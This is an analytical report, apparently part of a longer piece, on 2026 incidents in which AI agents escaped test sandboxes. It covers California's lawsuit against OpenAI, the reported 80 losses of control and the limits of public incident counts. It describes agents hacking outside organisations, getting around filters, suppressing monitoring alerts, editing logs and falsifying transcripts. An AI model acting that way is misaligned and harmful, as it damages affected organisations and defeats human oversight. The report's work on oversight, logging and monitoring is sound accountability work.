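It is unclear how serious the access was, because the accounts describe it differently. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, calls the target a health statistics portal. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports an allegation that models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites. California's lawyers, probably referring to this case, describe foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". None of these descriptions establishes that an agent read a patient's records. A statistics portal may hold only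 totals, and non-public data may not concern individuals.

### Inquiries in Washington and the states

A US Senate inquiry into OpenAI and a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation of the whole industry have so far given outsiders little information they can use. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, generally investigates in private, and Myrow notes that its investigations can take years.

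Besides Anthropic's answers to Representative Casar, Congress has testimony from METR that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The testimony is useful because it describes common practice across several companies, which no single developer's report can do.

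Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident, according to Myrow. The demand makes it legally risky for the company to delete transcripts that a court might later want, though it does not itself make any records public.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California has gone furthest. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, and around the end of that month his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta announced the subpoena a day after news of the FTC investigation broke. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16.

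The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company's nonprofit and its business arm, as defendants. The first of its two legal claims is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests models. The second is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. No court has ruled on any of the factual allegations, which the state makes "based on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not claim to know them all first-hand.

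#### The 80 incidents

In the most important new disclosure, Bonta's office writes that OpenAI recently admitted to it that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the office has reported this correctly, the figure comes from OpenAI itself, which has the best records and the least reason to exaggerate.

It is less certain what the figure counts, and the wording has changed as people repeated it. The complaint refers to losses of control. Bonta's announcement calls the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, writes that agents escaped containment more than 80 times and launched cyberattacks. These descriptions are not equivalent, because an agent can be out of control without leaving its sandbox, for example by misusing an internal login, and it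 can leave the sandbox without attacking anyone. IBTimes UK rightly warns that the figure covers cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The number of runs involved could be far higher than 80. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which Bonta counts as one incident. Without OpenAI's list, outsiders cannot tell whether the other incidents involved one agent each or hundreds. They also cannot calculate how often incidents occur per run, because OpenAI has not said how many runs it searched.

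Most of the incidents were unknown to the public. The state counts 27 that OpenAI had publicly reported by the time of the suit, while Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) counts 28 in OpenAI's public log. By either count, more than 50 incidents, about two thirds of the total, were missing from OpenAI's public reports. This assumes that OpenAI defined an incident the same way in public as in its answer to the state. If one published report covers several incidents in that answer, the unpublished share is smaller.

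Some of the affected organisations knew about these incidents when the public did not. According to allegations summarised by Inc. Russia, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations that its agents had entered their systems, and in some cases the agents had reached employees' personal data. Focal News, a little-known outlet, reports that the unnamed organisations include city, state and foreign government bodies, a federal agency, a law enforcement agency, schools or universities, international organisations and small businesses. If these accounts are right, dozens of organisations each knew about their own case, but none could see the pattern. Each also had reasons to keep quiet, since few public bodies want to announce that a company's test got into their systems.

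#### What the subpoena produced

The state says OpenAI provided "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. It alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

The outside messages are probably the notices that OpenAI sent to affected organisations, which would explain why the state can describe the kinds of victims but does not name them. The state's list includes no transcripts or internal correspondence. Wijk and two colleagues read about 1,300 transcripts in the summer at OpenAI's invitation. If the state's account is accurate, its attorney general has a subpoena but has so far seen less of the evidence than those three researchers.

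Unlike the researchers, who were not asking what OpenAI's staff had known, the state wants to establish that OpenAI broke the law, so the company's lawyers have a strong reason to hand over as little as they can. A subpoena gives a state the right to demand documents, but the recipient can object, redact and delay until a judge orders otherwise.

#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies that it stonewalled. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. In a statement to the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), he pointed to the technical report, the independent report, stronger safeguards and the new framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. He also objected that the suit "appears to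 single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found.

OpenAI and the state may both be describing the same events accurately, because a company can give several briefings and still withhold the list. The claim about severity is plausible, since several hundred agents attacking one company for more than two days would be hard to match. But only OpenAI can compare the incidents, and the state disputes OpenAI's judgement by pointing to the Australian case. The independent report covers only one attack, so it does not help with the comparison.

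Pusateri is right that other developers have had incidents. His complaint about the choice of defendant is fair, but it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public.

#### How far the complaint can be trusted

In the complaint, Bonta's lawyers chose a version of events that suits the state's case. They write that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. They omit OpenAI's own alert of July 19, which helped the two companies make the connection. The state's broader point still holds, because OpenAI missed the attack while it was going on.

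Much of the rest comes from OpenAI's own publications. The state cites the company's report in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites research OpenAI published a month later, finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Material like this is fairly safe to rely on, because OpenAI is unlikely to dispute it. The dispute is over the state's inferences about the company's culture and about what its leaders knew.

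Better detection does not by itself stop an incident. On September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK reports the state's claim that OpenAI detected this within minutes. Nothing stopped the run automatically, according to the state, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. Detection within minutes would be a large improvement on July, but two hours is a long time for an agent that can work much faster than people.

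#### What the case could bring out

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. He said it could also produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence.

Discovery is the more promising of the two for informing the public. It could produce evidence about the June 27 decision to let the test continue, which the outside investigators had no mandate to examine. But that evidence goes to the other side first. The public sees it when someone files it with the court or uses it at trial, and judges often let companies keep trade secrets sealed. Myrow warns that a settlement could end the case before any of that happens.

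The fines alone would not put much pressure on a company of OpenAI's size. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. The court could count differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled. The state also wants the company to give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct.

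In the days around the filing, OpenAI was also giving outside researchers more access, on its own terms, through a pilot. Participants will be able to see experimental models, training data and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia. Apollo Research, one of the participants, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. The researchers may well learn more than the state about how the models behave, but they cannot make OpenAI hand over the list of 80 incidents.

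## How selective the public record is

OpenAI's list of 80 incidents, if the company ever publishes it, will include only the incidents it found. The number of incidents the public hears about depends on how many happen and how many of those are never published. The number that are never published can change a great deal even if the agents behave exactly as before.

### A product of shares

The number of incidents that become public is the number that happened multiplied by the share that gets through every step between the event and publication.

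Suppose that 1,000 incidents happen in a year. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Systems record 90% of them, which leaves 900. Someone notices half of those, or 450. Staff trace 60% of the 450 to an agent and pass them on to people who can decide what to do, which leaves 270. Developers publish 20% of those:

1,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 54

The public hears about 54 incidents, or roughly one in 19. Outsiders will check only some of these accounts, so even fewer incidents will be verified.

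The next year, developers install better monitoring and notice all the recorded incidents instead of half. If nothing else changes, the public hears about 108. It would also hear about 108 if developers still noticed half but published 40% instead of 20%, or if 2,000 incidents happened and the shares stayed the same. The number of incidents doubles only in the last case, though a newspaper could describe any of the three as a doubling of AI incidents.

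The share of incidents that becomes public probably also differs by kind, which distorts the mix of incidents in the public record as well as the total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of the 1,000 incidents are severe, and that 30% of the severe ones and 2% of the 900 mild ones become public. The public record would then contain about 30 severe incidents and 18 mild ones, so severe incidents would make up over 60% of the record despite being only 10% of all incidents.

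Anthropic's public count of incidents rose from zero to three in July 2026, and to four in September, because the company noticed incidents that had all happened before it started looking.

In September, OpenAI introduced its disclosure framework and an internal process for reporting safety issues, as Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). More incidents should now reach people with authority, and more of those should reach the public, so OpenAI's published total would rise even if its agents behaved no worse.

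Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on press reports, writes that a trickle of incidents began to look like a flood in September. That fairly describes the news, but several of the September stories were about events in the spring. On September 26, for example, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agents had sent more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations trade data site between April and June and had got around a filter that was blocking them. A chart of incidents by publication date would peak in September, even though many of them happened several months earlier.

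Outsiders can estimate at most one of the shares for OpenAI. California's figures suggest that the company had published about a third of the incidents it had identified, but they do not show how many it had missed. OpenAI is still searching about 50 petabytes of data and has said the work will take months, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*. Any old incidents it finds will raise the total, even if no new ones occur.

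### One run in 23,500 and one run in 12

Anthropic's July search found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about one in 12. The two figures measure different things, so the roughly 1,900-fold difference between them doesn't show that agents misbehaved that much more often at AISI.

Anthropic counted runs in which a model got onto the internet and then into a real organisation's systems. AISI counted runs in which an agent acted outside the test's scope on the live internet, whether or not it achieved anything. AISI describes the most serious attempts as unsuccessful, so some of its ten runs might not have met Anthropic's criterion.

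The agents also had very different opportunities. Every AISI run combined open internet access with a hard task, whereas Anthropic's total covers all the cybersecurity test runs it identified in which Claude could have got online, including those where the agent had no reason to look beyond its task. All three of Anthropic's incidents involved test environments from one supplier, but Anthropic did not publish how many of the 141,006 runs used them. If 1,000 did (an invented figure), the rate in those environments would be 0.6%, roughly 140 times the overall rate.

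Adding uneventful runs can make almost any incident rate look small. When Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, it found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious, a rate of about one per 120 million transcripts. The rate was lower because most of the additional transcripts came from work that gave the models no way to reach the internet, not because the models had become safer since July.

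Neither count consists of independent events. AISI writes that its 19 actions "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one agent's sustained effort. For 10 cases in 122, a standard statistical calculation gives a range of about 4.5% to 14% for the rate. That calculation assumes that no run influences another, but some of AISI's agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Four of Anthropic's six runs were attempts at the same scenario and hit the same company, so a different name for the fictional target might have reduced the count from six to two.

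AISI's reviewers also had far less to read than Anthropic's. They combined automated scanning with expert analysis of 122 runs and probably missed little. Anthropic had to leave most of the reading to AI models and overlooked a whole set of transcripts.

AISI's figure helps show what some capable models do when given a hard task, an open internet connection and no filters. Anthropic's is a rough lower limit on how often its own cybersecurity tests led to a break-in. Neither figure estimates the rate in training or in ordinary use. AISI has since restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), so its next figure will not be comparable even with its first. If its next 122 runs contain no incidents, the reason may be the new controls rather than any improvement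 in the models' behavior.

### Tens of thousands of flagged episodes

The largest number in circulation comes from an Axios article of September 26, 2026, "Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents". Unnamed sources told the reporter, Mills, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases. Many were not yet public, and the sources expected the total to grow.

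The headline uses the term "security incidents", but the article covers model actions that outside evaluators would consider problematic, which is a much broader category. It includes both failed and successful attempts, and some of the cases come from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Most of the cases are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Many would therefore be near misses or responses to deliberate provocation.

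A total of this size is believable even if no agent touched an outside system. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of an adversarial experiment in which escaping was the only way to solve the task. At that rate, about 670,000 such runs would produce 10,000 attempts. Mills notes that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, though presumably most of these do not give the model a task it can solve only by escaping.

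Flagged episodes still need to be confirmed. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* explains that in OpenAI's review, AI systems pick out possible cases and people then examine the evidence. Even a good filter can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a million runs contain 100 real incidents, and a filter catches all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless runs. It flags about 10,100 runs, and only one in a hundred is a real incident. If the company made the filter more sensitive, the number of flagged runs would jump even though the agents' behavior hadn't changed.

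OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by September 26. This number is closer to a count of real events, but it includes cases that may not have been break-ins, because OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't tell whether the information its agents reached was meant to be public. One incident can lead to several notices, so the number is consistent with the roughly 80 incidents in California's complaint.

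Other outlets soon repeated the Axios figure, among them Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* and Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents*. Both cite Axios, so they add no evidence for the number. Clubic's *OpenAI et Anthropic travaillent sur des dizaines de milliers d’incidents de sécurité* says that none of the listed incidents could have had real-world consequences, but Mills had written only that most were not known to have caused harm, so some may have.

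### Delays from event to publication

Digital Trends observes that developers announced most of these incidents weeks or months late. The delays in five well-documented cases ranged from days to months:

| Case | Event (2026) | First noticed | First public account | Delay from the start of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest case from its July search | April | By July 24, by Anthropic | July 30 | 3 to 4 months |
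| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | June or earlier | June, by the wiki's moderators | Early September | At least 10 weeks |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August, by OpenAI | September 24 | 14 weeks |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | By July 16, by Hugging Face | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's role |
| AISI's cyber test | July 25 to 28 | July 28, by AISI | August 4 | 10 days |

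In the three slow cases, the developer either did not notice the incident at the time or did not treat it as urgent. In the two fast cases, someone monitoring a live system raised an alarm within days. A sandbox escape at OpenAI on September 20 fits the same pattern, since monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and the public knew within a week.

Organisations can publish quickly once they know what happened. Anthropic published six days after identifying its incidents, AISI seven days after its alert, and OpenAI one day after linking the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. But in the Medicare case, at least three weeks passed between OpenAI's discovery and the first public account.

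The wiki case suggests that how a developer classifies an incident also affects how long it takes to disclose it. Moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, and Fortune reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses linked to OpenAI, so someone at OpenAI probably knew about it before outside researchers published their findings in September. OpenAI's explanation, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, is that the Hugging Face attack was a traditional security incident, which it investigated immediately and disclosed the next day. It classed the wiki activity as misalignment. Security teams have long made a practice of notifying people who might be affected, but in June OpenAI had no published rule for reporting misalignment.

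Any table like this one makes delays look shorter than they are, because it can include only cases that have already become public. Anthropic's January incident took about eight months to become public. If an incident in September 2026 takes equally long, outsiders won't be able to count it until May 2027, so recent months will look quieter than they were. At the end of June 2026, a count of Anthropic's publicly known incidents from the first half of the year would have included none of the four, although at least two had already happened.

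### Estimating the total from two lists

Two incomplete lists of incidents can be used to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the number of incidents that appear on both gives an estimate of the total. Subtracting the number of distinct incidents on the lists gives the number missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second.

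In an invented example, developers report 40 incidents, security companies separately collect 30, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100 incidents. The developers' list contains 12 of the security companies' 30 incidents, or 40%. If those 30 are a fair sample of all incidents, the developers' list should also contain 40% of the total, and 40 is 40% of 100. The two lists together cover 58 different incidents, so about 42 are on neither.

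The calculation works only if being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Suppose the security companies read the developers' list and then look for similar incidents. They still collect 30 incidents, but now 24 of them are also on the developers' list. The estimate falls to 50, although 100 incidents happened. The two lists cover 46 different incidents, so a reader would conclude that only four were missing when the real number was 54.

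Similarly, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search for the same kind of event. Anthropic notified Irregular of its findings on July 27, and by the end of the month Irregular had told OpenAI about a case in its tests of OpenAI's models. OpenAI then published an account attributing the case to a misconfiguration that let models onto the public internet. The account came out on the same Tuesday as AISI's report, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), and Cyber Daily dates AISI's post to August 4.

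AISI had found its incident through its own alert, but the other disclosures formed a chain. If someone compared Irregular's list with the developers' lists, nearly every incident on Irregular's list would probably also be on the developers', because the companies had told each other. The formula would then put the number of missing incidents near zero. But both lists would be missing the same kinds of incidents, such as those in training or attacks on a developer's internal systems, because the search that started the chain did not cover them.

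Estimating the total from the overlap between two lists can go wrong even when the compilers had no contact, if some incidents are much easier to spot than others. Suppose there are 20 conspicuous incidents and 80 quiet ones, and each list catches 80% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the quiet ones. Each list then has 24 entries, and on average about 13.6 incidents are on both. The estimate is about 42, less than half the true total of 100. If affected organisations tend to publish only when the developer stays silent, the lists will instead overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

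A better comparison may be possible between OpenAI's internal list and the traces that outside researchers have found on public websites. Fortune (2026) reports several. Agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while working on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. They also requested one page of Vanderbilt University's news site tens of thousands of times, which left their database queries and a user's access key in a public log.

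If OpenAI had saved a dated copy of its list before the researchers published, someone could check what share of these cases was already on it. That share would be a direct but rough estimate of how much OpenAI notices, though only for incidents that leave traces on public websites.

### Reasons to keep quiet and reasons to publish

Fear of liability is probably the strongest reason companies stay silent. California built much of its complaint from OpenAI's own publications, and lawyers at other companies will have seen that. If an agent enters another organisation's systems, that organisation may also sue, and a detailed account of what went wrong would help its case. The company still has this reason to stay silent after it fixes the problem, and the reason may get stronger once a lawsuit begins.

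Concern for reputation can also discourage disclosure, although a company usually looks worse when others expose an incident than when it reports the incident itself. Protecting trade secrets is a narrower reason to withhold information. Transcripts can reveal how a developer trains and tests its models, so the company may reasonably withhold them, but it can still report that an agent entered someone's database without revealing its training methods.

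Unpatched flaws can justify a delay in publishing an incident. If a developer describes exactly how its agents got out of a sandbox before the software's maker has fixed the weakness, criminals can use the same route. This reason for delay no longer applies once customers have had time to install a fix. A developer can also report the event first and publish the technical details later.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave another reason for the slowness in September. He wrote that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" because it was balancing transparency with the need to understand petabytes of logs and work with affected organisations. TechSpot reports that the review uses roughly 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. The scale of the review explains why OpenAI can't quickly publish a complete list, but it could still publish confirmed cases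 one by one.

Developers also benefit from publishing. Anthropic got credit for openness with its July post, which ended with a comparison that favoured the company. Anthropic pointed out that it had found its incidents through a proactive review, that its models had used an open connection while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw, and that its newest model had stopped after identifying the target as real. The last point became much weaker in September, when the model rarely stopped in replays. Companies may also publish because they expect a journalist or an affected organisation to do so if they don't.

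Publicizing an incident can also advertise a model, since breaking into a well-defended company shows that the model is capable. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* notes that critics accused OpenAI and Anthropic of fearmongering and exaggeration. There is little direct evidence that either company published incidents as advertising. If that were the main motive, Anthropic would have had little reason to stress that its models used only basic techniques and that a faulty set-up had let them onto the internet.

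Together, these motives probably favour disclosing incidents that are dramatic, already fixed and likely to come out anyway. Outsiders, for example, revealed the unimpressive case of an agent flooding a university's web page with requests. But OpenAI's six September reports included plenty of unglamorous behaviour, such as inventing earnings figures.

### Understated or exaggerated

The best argument that the public record understates the problem starts with how people found the known incidents. Anthropic's incidents came to light through a competitor's announcement and preparations for an outside review, and chance events like these probably haven't revealed every incident.

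Most large searches have also taken place at two companies, while Meta and Google learned of their cases from Irregular. Other developers run agents too, and may have reported nothing only because they have not looked. Even OpenAI published far fewer incidents than the number of organisations it notified. A researcher at the evaluator Transluce, quoted by Clubic, called the cases seen so far the tip of the iceberg.

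The public record most plausibly exaggerates how serious and how typical the incidents are. Most of the best-known cases come from tests in which someone had switched off the safeguards and set a difficult or impossible hacking task. Counts often mix attempts with successes, and different sources can count the same event as one incident, ten runs, 19 actions or 700 agents.

Public accounts can also overstate what happened. Parekh reports that a Stanford security expert described the activity on the UN site as borderline hacking and very aggressive scraping (automated copying of web pages). OpenAI says it has found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Mills reports that some people at the company consider that attack a one-off because it involved unusual testing and an unreleased model.

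The public record can leave out many incidents and still make a typical one seem worse than it was. There is strong evidence that incidents are missing, since old ones keep turning up whenever someone looks in a new place. There is also fairly good evidence that headlines exaggerate how bad a typical incident was.

Serious incidents that leave few signs are the hardest to judge. Hugging Face caught its intruder because it had good monitoring and hundreds of agents were attacking at once. In April, Claude got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data, and the company seems not to have noticed for three months. A small business with weaker defences might never notice. The reliability of OpenAI's statement that nothing else was as severe therefore depends on how well its review can find intrusions that the victims missed.

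### Incident databases built from news

A researcher counting incidents will probably use a public database. Several of these, including the OECD's monitor of AI events, start from news reports, so an incident enters them only after it has become public and attracted press coverage. In the invented example above, such a database could contain at most 54 of the 1,000 incidents, and fewer if journalists ignored some. ROME's mining was public for more than two months before news organisations noticed it.

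For example, the OECD monitor's page on Anthropic's cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, links to news articles. An AI system wrote both the page's summary and the reasons for classing the event as an incident. The OECD warns that the information does not represent its official views.

The entry lists three break-ins by three models as a single incident and dates them between April and July 2026. It omits the January case, which was not yet public when Anthropic announced the changes the entry describes. Someone counting entries would therefore find one incident, although Anthropic now counts four.

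The database entry also gives misconfigured test environments as the cause. That was Anthropic's explanation in July, before it concluded that its models had also behaved recklessly. Anyone using the database to compare causes would classify these cases as operational error. The entry also wrongly lists the AI system's task as detecting events or anomalies, when the models had to break into a machine and retrieve a secret.

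Better data entry could fix the mistaken task and the outdated cause, but it could not add incidents that no one has published. Agreement among several databases would not help much either, because they draw on the same articles, which often rely on the same company post or the same unnamed sources.

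## What records an investigation needs

Incident databases repeat what companies publish, so to check a company's account, an investigator needs the records the company made while its agents were running. The attack on Hugging Face is the best available case for learning which records matter, because the outside investigators, Wijk and two colleagues, described in detail what they had and what they lacked.

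### Six kinds of record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the program that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are features of the situation, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are the agent's own failures, such as misreading a result.

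They argue that investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools to tell these causes apart. For example, an agent that fails to fix a bug may have reasoned badly, or its program may have shown it only some of the error messages. The transcript contains only what the agent saw, so investigators need the tool's log to find any messages the program left out.

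This list covers the agent but not the people supervising it. The aviation methods that Ezell and colleagues draw on also examine supervision and the organisation, and OpenAI's failure to act on early warnings shows why. A developer therefore needs to keep six kinds of record:

| Record | Question it helps to answer | What the Hugging Face investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript with reasoning | What did the agent do, and how did it explain its actions? | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
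| Time of every action | In what order did things happen, and how long did staff have to step in? | Approximate start and end of each run |
| Network and identity logs kept outside the sandbox | Which systems did the agent reach, and with whose login? | No direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Task, instructions and tools | Did the agent break a clear limit, and could it have solved the task? | The instructions, and an estimate of how many tasks were impossible |
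| Exact model version | Does the behaviour recur in a rerun, and which other models may share it? | The main model's identity, but no way to run it |
| Alerts and the staff's response | Who knew what, and why did they stop the run or let it continue? | Outside the agreed scope |

The network and identity logs must be stored outside the sandbox because an agent may be able to change anything inside it. In July, agents edited logs they found in their own containers. The edits did not affect the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism. Identity logs help only if each run has its own login, and many of OpenAI's runs did not have their own.

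A model's name doesn't identify which version was used. Developers save many versions during training, and these can behave differently. OpenAI reported that by July 23 it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the attack. It then found another saved version in light use and shut it down on July 29.

For alerts, the record should include the reason for each decision, such as why OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue in June.

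### Gaps in the Hugging Face evidence

The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them. An agent sometimes learned the time during a run, for instance by checking its machine's clock or receiving a dated reply from a website. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and spaced the steps between them evenly.

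The investigators tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and estimating it from the known times around it. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because most of the known times were close to others. The investigators also would have had fewer known times if the sandbox had kept the agents off the internet, since these times often existed only because agents had reached it without permission. Recording the time of each action as it happens would make such estimates unnecessary and take almost no effort.

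Container resets caused another gap by returning an agent to an earlier state and wiping its recent activity from the transcript. One agent noticed messages of its own on the board that it did not remember sending. The investigators estimate that resets erased 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Some transcripts also ended early.

The investigators could measure these losses because the message board was a second record of the same events. In their sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and only the likely author of six more. This suggested that the transcripts held a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

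Earlier in August, the same kind of check had exposed a much larger gap. The first 285 or so transcripts that OpenAI supplied contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. Without the board, the investigators could not easily have discovered that most of the evidence was missing.

Agents had made false entries in over 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only obvious ones but could not rule out subtler ones.

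The investigators also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that the investigators apparently could not do experiments that remove one factor at a time. This is a serious limitation, because Anthropic learned much of what it knows about its own incidents from such experiments. OpenAI moved its model to restricted storage, so someone could still run these experiments on it.

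### Tamper-evident logging

By July 19, agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored the message board, so they could have deleted or rewritten messages before OpenAI copied the board on July 20. Wijk and colleagues thought tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out. A tamper-evident log of what agents wrote to the board could have shown whether it happened.

The method uses a digest, a number that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same digest, and in practice any change to the text gives a different one. The log then works as follows:

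1. The system writes the first record and calculates its digest.
2. It puts that digest into the second record and calculates a new digest from the whole.
3. It does the same for every later record, so each digest depends on everything that came before.
4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest digest to someone outside the company, who keeps it.

Suppose a log records how many megabytes an agent sent out of its sandbox in four actions: 12, 45, 30 and 8. Real digests have dozens of digits, but this example uses a simpler rule. Each new digest is the previous digest multiplied by three, plus the new number, with only the last two digits kept. The starting digest is 0.

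| Record | Megabytes sent | Original digest | Digest if someone later changes 45 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 3 × 12 + 45 = 81 | 3 × 12 + 5 = 41 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 × 81 + 30 = 273, so 73 | 3 × 41 + 30 = 153, so 53 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 × 73 + 8 = 227, so 27 | 3 × 53 + 8 = 167, so 67 |

An outside evaluator holds the number 27. If an intruder only changes 45 to 5, the stored digest, 81, no longer fits the second record. If the intruder also recalculates all the later digests, the log is consistent again but ends in 67, which does not match the evaluator's number. With the toy rule, the intruder could also adjust another record until the log ended in 27. With the functions used in practice, finding such a match is infeasible.

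The protection depends on someone outside the developer holding a copy of the latest digest, because if the developer has the only copy, anyone with administrator control can replace it. An intruder can also alter recent records before the next digest goes out, so a system that sends one a day leaves up to a day's records exposed.

The method cannot show that a record was true when it was written. If the agent sent 45 megabytes but the log recorded 5 from the start, the system would calculate its digests from the 5, the evaluator would receive 67, and every later check would succeed. The false entries in the July transcripts were of this kind. To expose them, an investigator needs a second record from a different system, such as network equipment outside the sandbox that measured 45 megabytes leaving.

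### Why stored transcripts go unread

A complete and authentic transcript is useful only once someone reads it. The transcripts from the July attack were often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If they averaged five million tokens, one person working full-time would need about 160 years to read all 1,300.

Wijk and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. They had free use of the model, worth roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, reading the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search would cost more than $40 million. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's transcripts may be shorter and Wijk and colleagues searched their full set twelve times. But it explains why developers usually filter transcripts first and read only a small share of them closely.

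The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception missed the agents' false entries. The investigators came across those during follow-up work and then added a search specifically for tampering, which still missed some cases they knew about. A model used to read transcripts can easily overlook behaviour that nobody thought to describe to it.

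People also have to read what the model produces. The investigators had no time to review much of the output of three of their searches, including the latest one for agents evading security checks. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the model's mistakes, but no human team could have covered the material in the days they had.

A developer can measure how much its automated reader misses by mixing transcripts of known incidents into a batch of ordinary transcripts and counting how many of the incidents the reader finds. The test is more convincing if outsiders choose the incidents.

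### OpenAI's plan to monitor reasoning

Reading transcripts weeks later cannot stop an incident, so OpenAI plans to have AI monitors read them while the agents are still working. OpenAI says in its August report that monitors now check the reasoning and actions of its frontier models in reinforcement learning and testing, and of the agents its staff use for coding. It wants to extend this to all work in which a model has tools. The monitors look for signs of problems such as deception, sabotage, data theft and attempts to get around security.

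When a monitor flags something, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

The 30-minute goal starts when a monitor flags the activity, not when the agent acts. The total delay also depends on how soon the monitor reads each step, and OpenAI gives no figure for that. The rule about pausing may matter more than the speed of the alert. In June, staff traced an alert to a real problem and let the test continue, whereas the new rule would have required them to pause it.

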